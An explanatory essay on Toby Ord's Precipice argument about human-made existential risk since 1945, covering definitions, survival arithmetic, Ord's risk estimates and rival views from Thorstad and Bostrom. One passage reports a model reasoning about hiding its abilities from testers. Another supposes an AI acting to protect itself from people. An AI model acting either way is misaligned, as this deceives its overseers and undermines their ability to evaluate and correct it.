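# The Precipice Argument: Whether Human-Made Existential Risk Since 1945 Is Too High to Last

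## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The Precipice argument is the claim that the danger humanity poses to itself is now too great to last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord holds that for nearly all of its history, humanity faced only natural threats, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which posed little danger in any one century. In his view, since the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, human activity has posed a greater danger than all natural threats combined. He estimates the risk at about one in six for the present century, a level humanity could not survive for many centuries in a row. Either people will reduce the risk or it will destroy them, so the dangerous period must be short. Ord calls this period the Precipice and expects it to end within a few centuries.

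This is the brief-danger view, and it has two main rivals. On the lasting-danger view, risk will probably stay high or rise for as long as humanity survives, so a long future is unlikely. On the low-risk view, human-made risk never reached an unsustainable level.

### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the later definition that most writers now quote, which is a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

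Extinction is the clearest kind of existential catastrophe, but Bostrom includes three others. The first is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology allows, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers. In the second, humanity reaches those limits, but in a bad form that can't be fixed. In the third, it reaches them in a good form and then permanently ruins its prospects. People could therefore go on living for a very long time after an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also doesn't use "humanity" to mean the biological species, so a gradual change into some worthwhile successor would not have to be a catastrophe.

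Global catastrophe is a much wider category. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a loose definition by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which covers anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Covid did such damage but was not an existential risk, as Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update to the book. Bostrom borrows a more extreme case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everybody. The first war would be the worst disaster in history, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

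Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* reports that in one forecasting tournament, experts and people with strong forecasting records judged extinction from AI to be ten to a hundred times less likely than a catastrophe from AI.

In defining existential catastrophe, Ord deliberately leaves open how much potential humanity must lose, provided that very little remains. He dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys deeper disagreements, including whether to define a catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value (the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability).

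These choices affect how to read any published number. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single extinction probability can be informative when, among other things, its time horizon and endpoint are clear. These often differ between estimates. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper critical of some common arguments about existential risk, lists three well-known estimates for the period to 2100. Ord's is for existential catastrophe, the astronomer Martin Rees's is for the collapse of civilisation, and one from a 2008 Oxford conference is for extinction.

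### Natural risk, human-made risk and the risk level

Natural risk is existential risk from causes that our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural disease. Human-made risk ("anthropogenic" in the literature) arises from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI. The distinction depends on the cause, so an asteroid strike would be a human-made risk if people had steered the asteroid towards the Earth by misusing technology meant to deflect it.

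The distinction matters because humanity has survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with the new ones. Bostrom takes the long record as a reason to think that no natural risk is likely to destroy humanity in the next hundred years.

The risk level, written r, is the probability of existential catastrophe in a given century, assuming humanity survives to the start of that century. If r is 10 percent in every century, the probability as of today that catastrophe strikes in the third century from now is only 8.1 percent, because humanity must first survive the two centuries before it.

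"Probability" here means a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. In Bostrom's example, even an empty cave is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. A high r may therefore partly reflect ignorance.

### Sagan's time of perils

Ord took the framing of his argument from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that might be common to many worlds. Life appears, then intelligence, then technology, and science brings the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

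Sagan thought that humanity had reached this point, as the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out. But he named several dangers that began at different times, including nuclear and biological weapons, greenhouse gases and damage to the ozone layer. He did not predict the outcome.

Ord opens his first chapter with Sagan's passage and defines the period more precisely. He starts it with the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb (16 July 1945, according to The Irish Times's review of the book) because, he argues, that was when the threat to humanity from within first exceeded the threats from the natural world. He thinks the period will probably last a few centuries at most.

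Later writers have turned Sagan's image into the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* models the hypothesis with three quantities: the risk level during the perilous period, the number of centuries the period lasts, and the much lower risk level afterwards. Ord calls the safe condition that follows the period "existential security".

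### The arithmetic of survival

To last n centuries, humanity has to get through every one of them. The chance of doing so is a product with one factor for each century:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the risk level is the same throughout, this shortens to (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 10 percent, a round figure for illustration, the chance of surviving one century is 90 percent, two centuries 81 percent, and ten centuries 35 percent. The chance halves about every 6.6 centuries, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that, for systems with a constant chance of failure, the same ratio of logarithms relates the time spans for any two survival probabilities. The span with a 90 percent chance of survival, here one century, is about 15 percent as long as the span with an even chance.

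Small differences in r have large effects over long spans:

| Risk level per century | Survival chance halves every | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 660 years | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 69,000 years | 99% | 90% |

No sharp line separates a sustainable level of risk from an unsustainable one. Any constant risk above zero eventually makes survival unlikely, so what counts as too high depends on the time span. In an essay for the United Nations, reproduced in the website post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, Ord considers something like the 3,000 centuries that humanity has already lived. Over that span, even a risk of 0.1 percent a century leaves only about a 5 percent chance of survival.

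Humanity could still have a long future if the risk fell without reaching zero. If the risk is 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 percent. If instead, in line with the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is 10 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, humanity has a 73 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. That chance would be roughly 1 in 38,000 if the risk stayed at 10 percent.

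The constant-risk formula also assumes that r is known. In practice nobody knows it, and even a good estimate of the risk for one century does not determine the chance of surviving a hundred. Someone might think the risk is equally likely to be zero in every century or 20 percent in every century. Their estimate for the coming century would be 10 percent, as in the first example, but they should give a 10,000-year future a chance of about 50 percent, because humanity is certain to last that long if the risk is zero.

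### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Three different statements lie close together in this debate, and a person can accept one of them without accepting the next.

Ord claims that either risk will fall to a sustainable level or humanity will perish. Arithmetic partly supports this, because if risk never drops below some fixed amount, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. How quickly it shrinks depends on that amount, so Ord needs his high estimate of present risk to conclude that one of the two outcomes will happen within a few centuries rather than eventually. He doesn't assign a probability to either outcome here, so someone who thinks humanity is doomed can accept the claim as readily as someone who thinks it will be safe by 2200.

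The claim is that if humanity has a long future, the period of high human-made existential risk must be brief. This leaves open whether humanity will have a long future, just as a coach who tells a runner she must speed up to finish in three hours isn't predicting that she will finish in that time.

The **prediction** is that the danger will be brief and safety will follow. Making it requires judging whether safety or catastrophe is more likely, which Ord does separately. He thinks humanity will probably make it through because people can address risks that come from their own actions.

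The time of perils hypothesis resembles the conditional but is stronger. It says that if humanity survives the next few centuries, it will reach lasting safety, whereas the conditional starts by assuming a long future. If risk stayed constant at 10 percent per century, humanity would still have a 73 percent chance of surviving three centuries. One can therefore expect people to be around in 2300 and still doubt that they will be any safer than we are.

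People who hold the brief-danger view accept the either/or claim and the conditional. They don't have to accept the prediction, because a catastrophe next century would also make the danger brief. Ord accepts all three claims.

Holders of the lasting-danger view can accept both the either/or and the conditional, but they reject the prediction. Because they do not expect the risk to fall, the conditional gives them a reason to doubt that the future will be long. *High risk, low reward* gives a reason for this view. If new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make later centuries more dangerous still. The paper concludes only that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. "Lasting" means for as long as humanity survives, which may not be long. At a risk of 10 percent a century, humanity probably would not survive a millennium, while at 1 percent the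 danger could last for many thousands of years.

People who hold the low-risk view think the either/or applies only to an imaginary world in which r is high. They think the risk in the actual world doesn't have to fall, because it is already low enough for humanity to live with for a very long time. They also reject the conditional, since humanity could have a long future after 1945 without going through a perilous period first. They may well expect safety, but as a continuation of the present.

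## The case that present risk is unsustainable and the danger must be brief

Ord's argument combines a piece of history with a set of estimates. The history explains why the danger is new, and Ord uses the estimates to show that it can't go on for long. Ord sets it out in running prose in his first chapter. As numbered premises, it goes like this:

1. Natural risk is low. Humanity has lived through about 2,000 centuries of it, and all natural causes together pose a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century.
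2. Humanity's power has grown enormously, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".
3. When the first atomic bomb went off in 1945, the threat from humanity itself became greater than the threat from nature.
4. The risk was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one.
5. If power keeps outgrowing wisdom, the risk will be higher next century, and higher again in each century after that.
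6. Humanity can't survive many centuries of risk at this level.
7. The period is therefore unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries, "one way or another". Either humanity lowers the risk to a sustainable level or it destroys itself.

Ord uses "wisdom" to mean humanity's ability to make good decisions about its future. He doesn't recommend slowing technology down to let wisdom catch up, because if one country held back, others could continue and create much the same risk. He also thinks that without technology, natural disasters would eventually wipe humanity out.

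Ord denies that extinction is inevitable, or even the most likely result of scientific progress, because people can stop the dangers they cause. He is also not certain of the story as a whole. In 2020 he estimated about a three-quarters chance that humanity is close to a "hinge of history", a time that decides much of what comes after it, and added that he hoped it wasn't.

The premises about nature and the atomic bomb show that the danger is new and that humans are its main source. Ord needs the estimate of 1 in 6 to show that the risk is too high to last.

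### Where the figure of 1 in 6 comes from

The figure is the total of a table in the book. Each line gives Ord's best guess at the chance that one source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through most of the lines with him when the book came out. The blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the others.

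| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
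| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord doesn't count naturally arising pandemics as natural risk, because air travel, modern medicine and other changes have altered how diseases spread and how well people can resist them. "Other human-made risks" covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments. If the risks are independent, their combined probability is about 18 percent, close to Ord's rounded total.

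AI and engineered pandemics account for about 70 percent of the sum. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that his 10 percent figure for AI is the product of two estimates. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that humanity will lose control of its future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that the book also mentions deliberate misuse of powerful AI and a slow shift of power from people to AI systems, but doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent includes them. If the figure excludes them, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI may be higher than the table suggests.

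The difference between 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones comes from intent. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and killing its host helps only when it aids that spread. A weapons programme, or a cult that wants everyone dead, could design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. Ord worries less about accidents with pathogens that scientists have made more dangerous in the laboratory, since these would still be fairly similar to natural ones.

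The table sorts risks by their direct cause, so it leaves out conditions that worsen several risks at once. War between great powers is the main example. Ord thinks it effectively adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war alone. He also thinks such a war, or the threat of one, could make other dangers harder to manage.

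All these numbers are personal judgments. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't expect readers to feel compelled to accept them. He published them because a phrase such as "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent. In the table's caption, he says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even this too confident, and argues that some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For the largest risks, errors of that size could only be overestimates, because ten times Ord's total of 1 in 6 would exceed 100 percent.

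Ord's figure of 1 in 6 already allows for efforts to reduce the risk. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring these dangers while its power grew, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. He expects people to do better than that, partly because near misses will make the power of AI and biotechnology hard to ignore. The 1 in 3 estimate is therefore the better starting point for asking what would happen if nothing changed, although Ord admits that "business as usual" is hard to define.

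### How long humanity could last at each level

The survival formula from the previous section shows what each of these estimates would mean if it held in every century.

| Risk level per century | What Ord uses the figure for | Survival chance halves every | Chance of lasting ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | The next hundred years, if people mostly ignore the risks | 1.7 centuries | 2% |
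| 1 in 6 | The next hundred years, allowing for people's likely response | 3.8 centuries | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | The twentieth century | 69 centuries | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Nuclear war | 693 centuries | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | All natural risk | 6,900 centuries | 99.9% |

Ord's conclusion holds up well if the risk is 1 in 6 per century. Humanity would then have an even chance of lasting about 380 years and about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand. Surviving that long would be unlikely but possible, so "cannot survive many centuries" is a claim about probability.

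The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate. If the true risk were a third as high, at 1 in 18, the chance of survival would halve about every 12 centuries, and humanity would have a 56 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The period could then easily last longer than the few centuries Ord expects. If the risk were a tenth as high, at 1 in 60, the chance of survival would halve about every 41 centuries. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk at only 1 percent would still have a strong case for working on it, but might think the period could go on for a very long time.

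### "Greater than natural" and "unsustainable" are different thresholds

On Ord's own figures, human-made risk passed natural risk in 1945 but didn't reach an unsustainable level until later.

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 per century, is ten times his estimate for all natural risks combined. That is enough to make humanity the main threat to itself, but at that rate its chance of survival would halve only about every 69,000 years. Ord has said he guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war. So he doesn't claim that the atomic bomb alone made the risk too high to last.

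The estimate for the whole twentieth century is higher, at 1 in 100, but still doesn't imply a short period. Even if nearly all of this risk fell in the 55 years after the first atomic test, the rate in those years was about 1.8 percent per century. At that rate, the chance of survival would halve only about every 38 centuries.

Without AI and engineered pandemics, the total risk in Ord's table falls from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. Most of the remainder comes from the two entries for unforeseen and other human-made risks. Removing those as well leaves nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, naturally arising pandemics and natural disasters, which together come to about 0.3 percent per century. At that rate, the chance of survival would halve about every 22,000 years.

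The unsustainable level of risk therefore comes mainly from technologies that were still developing when Ord wrote. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't really think a catastrophe from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic could happen the following year, but that either could well happen within a hundred years. So in 2020 the claim that risk is unsustainable was largely a forecast, and little of that risk had been present in most years since 1945.

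Ord can reply that 1945 still marks the start of a single process, in which humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Nuclear weapons were the first product of that process, and AI and engineered pathogens are later ones. This is a reasonable way to divide up history. But a person can agree with everything he says about 1945 and still reject the conclusion that the danger must be brief, by giving lower estimates of the risk from AI and engineered pandemics.

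### Ord's revisions since 2020

Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for pandemics and AI, some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He had rounded most of the original figures to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of them had moved very far.

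On climate, the world had moved away from the worst path for emissions, and scientists had narrowed the likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord distinguishes the change in emissions, which lowered the risk, from the narrower range, which showed that the risk had always been lower than scientists feared.

The nuclear changes were Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect that the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States would lapse in 2026, and the withdrawal of a donor that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord thought that arsenals would probably grow. This matters for his estimate, which he had kept low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction.

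Neither change affects the argument much. Climate change and nuclear war are among the smaller human-made risks in the table, and even a fivefold rise in the nuclear estimate would add less than half a percentage point to the total. Changes to the pandemic and AI estimates would matter far more.

For pandemics, Ord weighed the rapid development of Covid vaccines, several of which were ready within a year, against weak preparation for the next pandemic. He also noted that language models could help more people learn how to make dangerous pathogens.

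On AI, he welcomed governments' new interest in safety but worried about the race between large technology companies. He was somewhat encouraged that language models had replaced game-playing systems at the forefront of the field, because they learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about human values, and don't have to pursue goals of their own.

By November 2025 part of that good news had faded. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord said that developers had gone back to reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and that this had made language models behave more like agents again. He described one model that reasoned about how to hide its abilities from the people testing it. In the book he had called the case for existential risk from AI more speculative than the case for any other major risk he covered, and he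 now called it "certainly less speculative". He also said that AI might not cause a catastrophe at all. A case can become less speculative without the probability going up, so these remarks aren't a new estimate.

### Whether 1 in 6 is a rate for every century

The survival table assumes the same risk in every century. Ord's estimate is for one particular century, and people disagree about whether it is fair to extend it to others. Some critics have cited his figure as an example of the view that risk is very high in every century, but other readers have objected that he never said so. One of the critics accepted that the wording was misleading, but explained that writing "if risk stays constant" at every step had made the argument clumsy to read.

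Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay at 1 in 6 per century. Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates includes another figure from Ord's book, about a 1 in 2 chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. If the chance of getting through the next hundred years is 5 in 6, the chance of succeeding after that must be about 60 percent. This leaves at most a 40 percent chance of existential catastrophe across all later centuries. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the total risk would exceed 40 percent in less than three centuries.

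Ord's argument doesn't require the risk to be constant. He supposes that it stays at its present level, works out that humanity probably wouldn't survive for long, and concludes that the situation can't last. If the risk instead rises, as he expects if power keeps outgrowing wisdom, the conclusion follows even more easily. When Ord uses a constant rate with Wiblin and colleagues, he presents it as a very simple model, in which humanity's expected lifespan in centuries is one divided by the risk per century, or six centuries at a risk of 1 in 6.

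However, the supposition fits some risks better than others. In an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Andy Fitch asked Ord about the difference between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, such as having thousands of nuclear missiles ready to launch. A transition risk comes from going through a change, such as the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Humanity should leave a dangerous state quickly, but may do better to go through a dangerous transition slowly.

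Ord's largest estimate, 10 percent for AI, looks like a transition risk. If that risk recurred every century, the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten centuries would be about 65 percent. But he reached the 10 percent by combining the chance that the transition happens this century with a 20 percent chance that it goes badly. If humanity goes through the transition only once, and the chance of it going badly is 20 percent whenever it happens, the total risk from AI cannot exceed 20 percent.

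Without AI, the other risks in Ord's table come to about 1 in 11 per century for later centuries. At that rate, the chance of survival halves about every 7.6 centuries. The danger would still be too high to last, but it could go on for twice as long.

Besides lowering the risk or perishing, humanity might survive a badly managed transition by luck. The risk from that transition would then be over, even if people had become no wiser.

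Other risks in the table are harder to treat as one-off events. People will be able to engineer pathogens for as long as they have the knowledge and equipment. The table also puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, and later centuries may bring new ones. If a 1 in 30 risk recurred every century, the chance of survival would halve about every 20 centuries, even if humanity had dealt with every danger it knows about today.

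## The case that the danger will last

Ord thinks the danger began because humanity's power outgrew its wisdom, and he expects people to end it. Those who think the danger will last can agree with him about how it began, but they doubt that it will end safely, because later technology will be even more powerful.

### From past technology to future risk

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *High risk, low reward*. He addresses those he calls pessimists, who think existential risk this century is very high, and uses 20 percent as a working figure. They think the risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. But future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's, so by the same reasoning future risk should be higher still. To avoid that conclusion, pessimists have to show that people will soon learn to manage what they invent. Thorstad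 examines three arguments for this and finds them inconclusive. He sets aside a fourth, that advanced AI might end the danger.

Thorstad accepts the pessimists' high estimate of present risk only for the sake of argument. He challenges those who hold that estimate but also expect a safe future, so his argument doesn't affect anyone who thinks present risk is low. In an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later paper he says only that it is not well supported.

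The weaker wording, that nobody has a good argument that risk will fall, doesn't show that risk will stay high. Risk might rise and fall repeatedly, or drift with no trend. Anyone who thinks the danger will last also needs a positive reason to expect new dangers to keep coming.

Ord provides part of that reason. He told Fitch that new risks will arise ever faster, but that he believes humanity will never face a more dangerous period than this one. Both can be true if people get better at handling risks faster than the risks multiply. Someone who agrees with Ord about the pace of new risks but doubts that people will improve that quickly would conclude that the danger will last.

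The trend is weak evidence because it rests on Ord's estimates for just two centuries, the second of which is largely a forecast. Farming, writing and the steam engine also made humanity more powerful, but by Ord's account none gave it the means to destroy itself. The case for extrapolating therefore depends on having a reason to expect later inventions to be dangerous.

### The urn of inventions

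In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

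Faster progress could increase the risk even if the average invention became no more dangerous. Suppose that each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. If people make 100 such inventions in a century, the risk for that century is about 10 percent. If they make 200, it is about 18 percent.

Inventors may also not know how dangerous their invention is. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, expecting a force of 6 megatons. They had assumed only one of the two types of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion, but both did, and the force was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first atomic test, scientists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake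 was in the calculation about the bomb's force and not the one about the atmosphere.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, with the world organised as it is now, at least one possible technology would very likely destroy the civilisation that invented it. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

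The hypothesis covers much more than existential risk. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastating if it is at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size. Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, limited to existential catastrophe. The lasting-danger view depends on this version, which is harder to support.

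Dangerous inventions might also run out. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises the possibility that the rapid technological growth of recent centuries is an anomaly and will level off this century, in which case new dangers would appear more slowly. But according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), most future technologies might be ones that nobody has yet imagined. If so, we cannot say that few dangerous inventions remain.

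Even if nothing were left to invent, humanity would not be safe. No new transition risks would arise, but people would still have existing technologies and know how to engineer a pathogen. Risk might therefore stop rising without falling to a sustainable level. Bostrom considers a deliberate halt to all invention unrealistic, and he would count it as an existential catastrophe in itself.

### Destructive power in more hands

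An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. This is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, for reasons such as hatred, extortion, mental illness or curiosity.

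His argument depends on how many people could build a weapon of mass destruction. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is one in a million, and that it is the same among people with the necessary skills. If 10,000 specialists can build a weapon, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them wants to use it. If a million people can build it, the chance is 63 percent, and if ten million can, it is almost certain. So the danger grows as the technology spreads, even if people become no more malicious.

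Biological weapons could reach this point sooner than nuclear ones, because a pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If such a project could produce one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could produce a pathogen able to kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Some groups have already shown the motive, as both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Access to knowledge has changed more recently, which is why language models worry Ord.

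Making people less violent would help only a little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. If one attacker is enough, cutting the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would make little difference.

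One reply is that technology also strengthens defence, as when better biology brings vaccines as well as pathogens. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once people can afford protection against it. If attackers make N attempts in a century, and each has an independent chance q of getting past every defence, humanity survives with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. With 100 attempts and defences that stop 99 percent of them, the chance of survival is 37 percent. If the defences stop 99.99 percent, the chance rises to 99 percent. New technology might lead to ten times as many attempts, but if it also makes each one ten times less likely to succeed, the overall risk hardly changes.

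The extrapolation has a serious problem, because knowing that technology will become more powerful isn't enough to know whether attack or defence will gain more from it. Those who think the danger will last can reply that protection often comes late and sometimes may not come at all. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that could protect the world against nuclear weapons, and that for some threats attackers could keep the advantage however far technology advances. He recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones where possible, but this takes deliberate effort and he considers it difficult to do well.

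### Rivalry that rewards speed

Governments and companies that do not want a disaster may still risk one to stay ahead of a rival. Bostrom imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1 percent chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they feared that Germany was building a bomb, and they might have decided that a test was worth the risk.

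Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to build AI more intelligent than people. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful. Ord worries about this kind of race between technology companies.

If rivalry is a cause of the danger, solving the problems of one technology won't end it, because the next one can start another race. The Cold War gives this some support. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

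Technology can also make a rivalry less dangerous. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because they had missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. Many nuclear strategists believe this made a first strike less tempting. But Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to weaken this ability to strike back, especially for countries with small or less advanced arsenals. So even when new weapons reduce the risk, the reduction may be temporary.

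### Four more centuries

Thorstad uses a simple model, based on work by Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski, to show what a lasting danger would mean. If the risk is the same in every century, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity would survive four full centuries on average. (Ord's simpler formula, one divided by the risk per century, gives five because it also counts the century in which the catastrophe happens.) Humanity would have about an 11 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 10,000.

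These figures are for a constant risk, but the extrapolation suggests that the risk will rise. If it started at 20 percent and rose by five percentage points each century, the expected future would shrink from four centuries to about 2.4.

This view is consistent, and it fits Ord's claim that humanity must either reduce the risk or perish. Supporters who put the risk at 20 percent per century agree with Ord on roughly how short the dangerous period will be, but they expect it to end in catastrophe. To prove them wrong, a critic would have to show that the risk will fall or that it was never that high.

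How long the danger lasts also affects how much good people can do by reducing risk now. Suppose they cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. If every later century still carries a 20 percent risk, the cut adds only a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future. If instead the danger lasts just two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the same cut adds about 16 centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it will last all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

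Ord calls defeatism "a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Thorstad's model helps explain how it could be. If people cut the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent in this century alone, they add 0.9 centuries to the expected future. If people in every century do the same, they add 45 centuries. So a generation that expects later ones to do nothing has less reason to act, and if every generation thinks this way, the risk stays at 20 percent.

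Ord's charge is a good reason not to treat the worse outcome as settled. It doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely, because people may fail to cooperate even when they know how bad the consequences would be. People can also believe the danger will last without giving up. Thorstad has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe, and he accepts that more work on these risks could be quite valuable. But he doubts that its value is astronomical if the danger lasts.

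## The case that human-made risk was never so high

At either Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 or Thorstad's working figure of 20 percent, present risk would be too high to last. People who hold the low-risk view reject such figures. They can accept that a war or an engineered pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people, but they argue that an existential catastrophe would have to be far worse. They also argue that the high estimates rest on personal judgement because there is no record to check them against.

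### How hard it is to kill everyone

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. About eight billion people are alive today, so a disaster would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of people would still leave eight million survivors.

No recorded disaster has come close to an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, but civilisation there recovered. By one estimate, epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same death rate worldwide today would leave 800 million people alive.

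Some of the survivors would also be very hard to reach. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, reports that participants pointed to the two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. An AI system protecting itself from people would have little reason to hunt these groups down.

For most hazards, researchers have struggled to describe any direct path to extinction. Climate change and the loss of species could do enormous harm, but nobody has shown convincingly how either would kill everyone. To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to infect nearly all of humanity and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Several disasters in a row could more plausibly cause extinction, for example if a war left countries unable to contain a pandemic, but they would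 still have to reach people in remote places.

This argument is weaker for threats that could spread through the whole environment. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. The biologists thought such bacteria could probably get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A remote village might then offer little protection.

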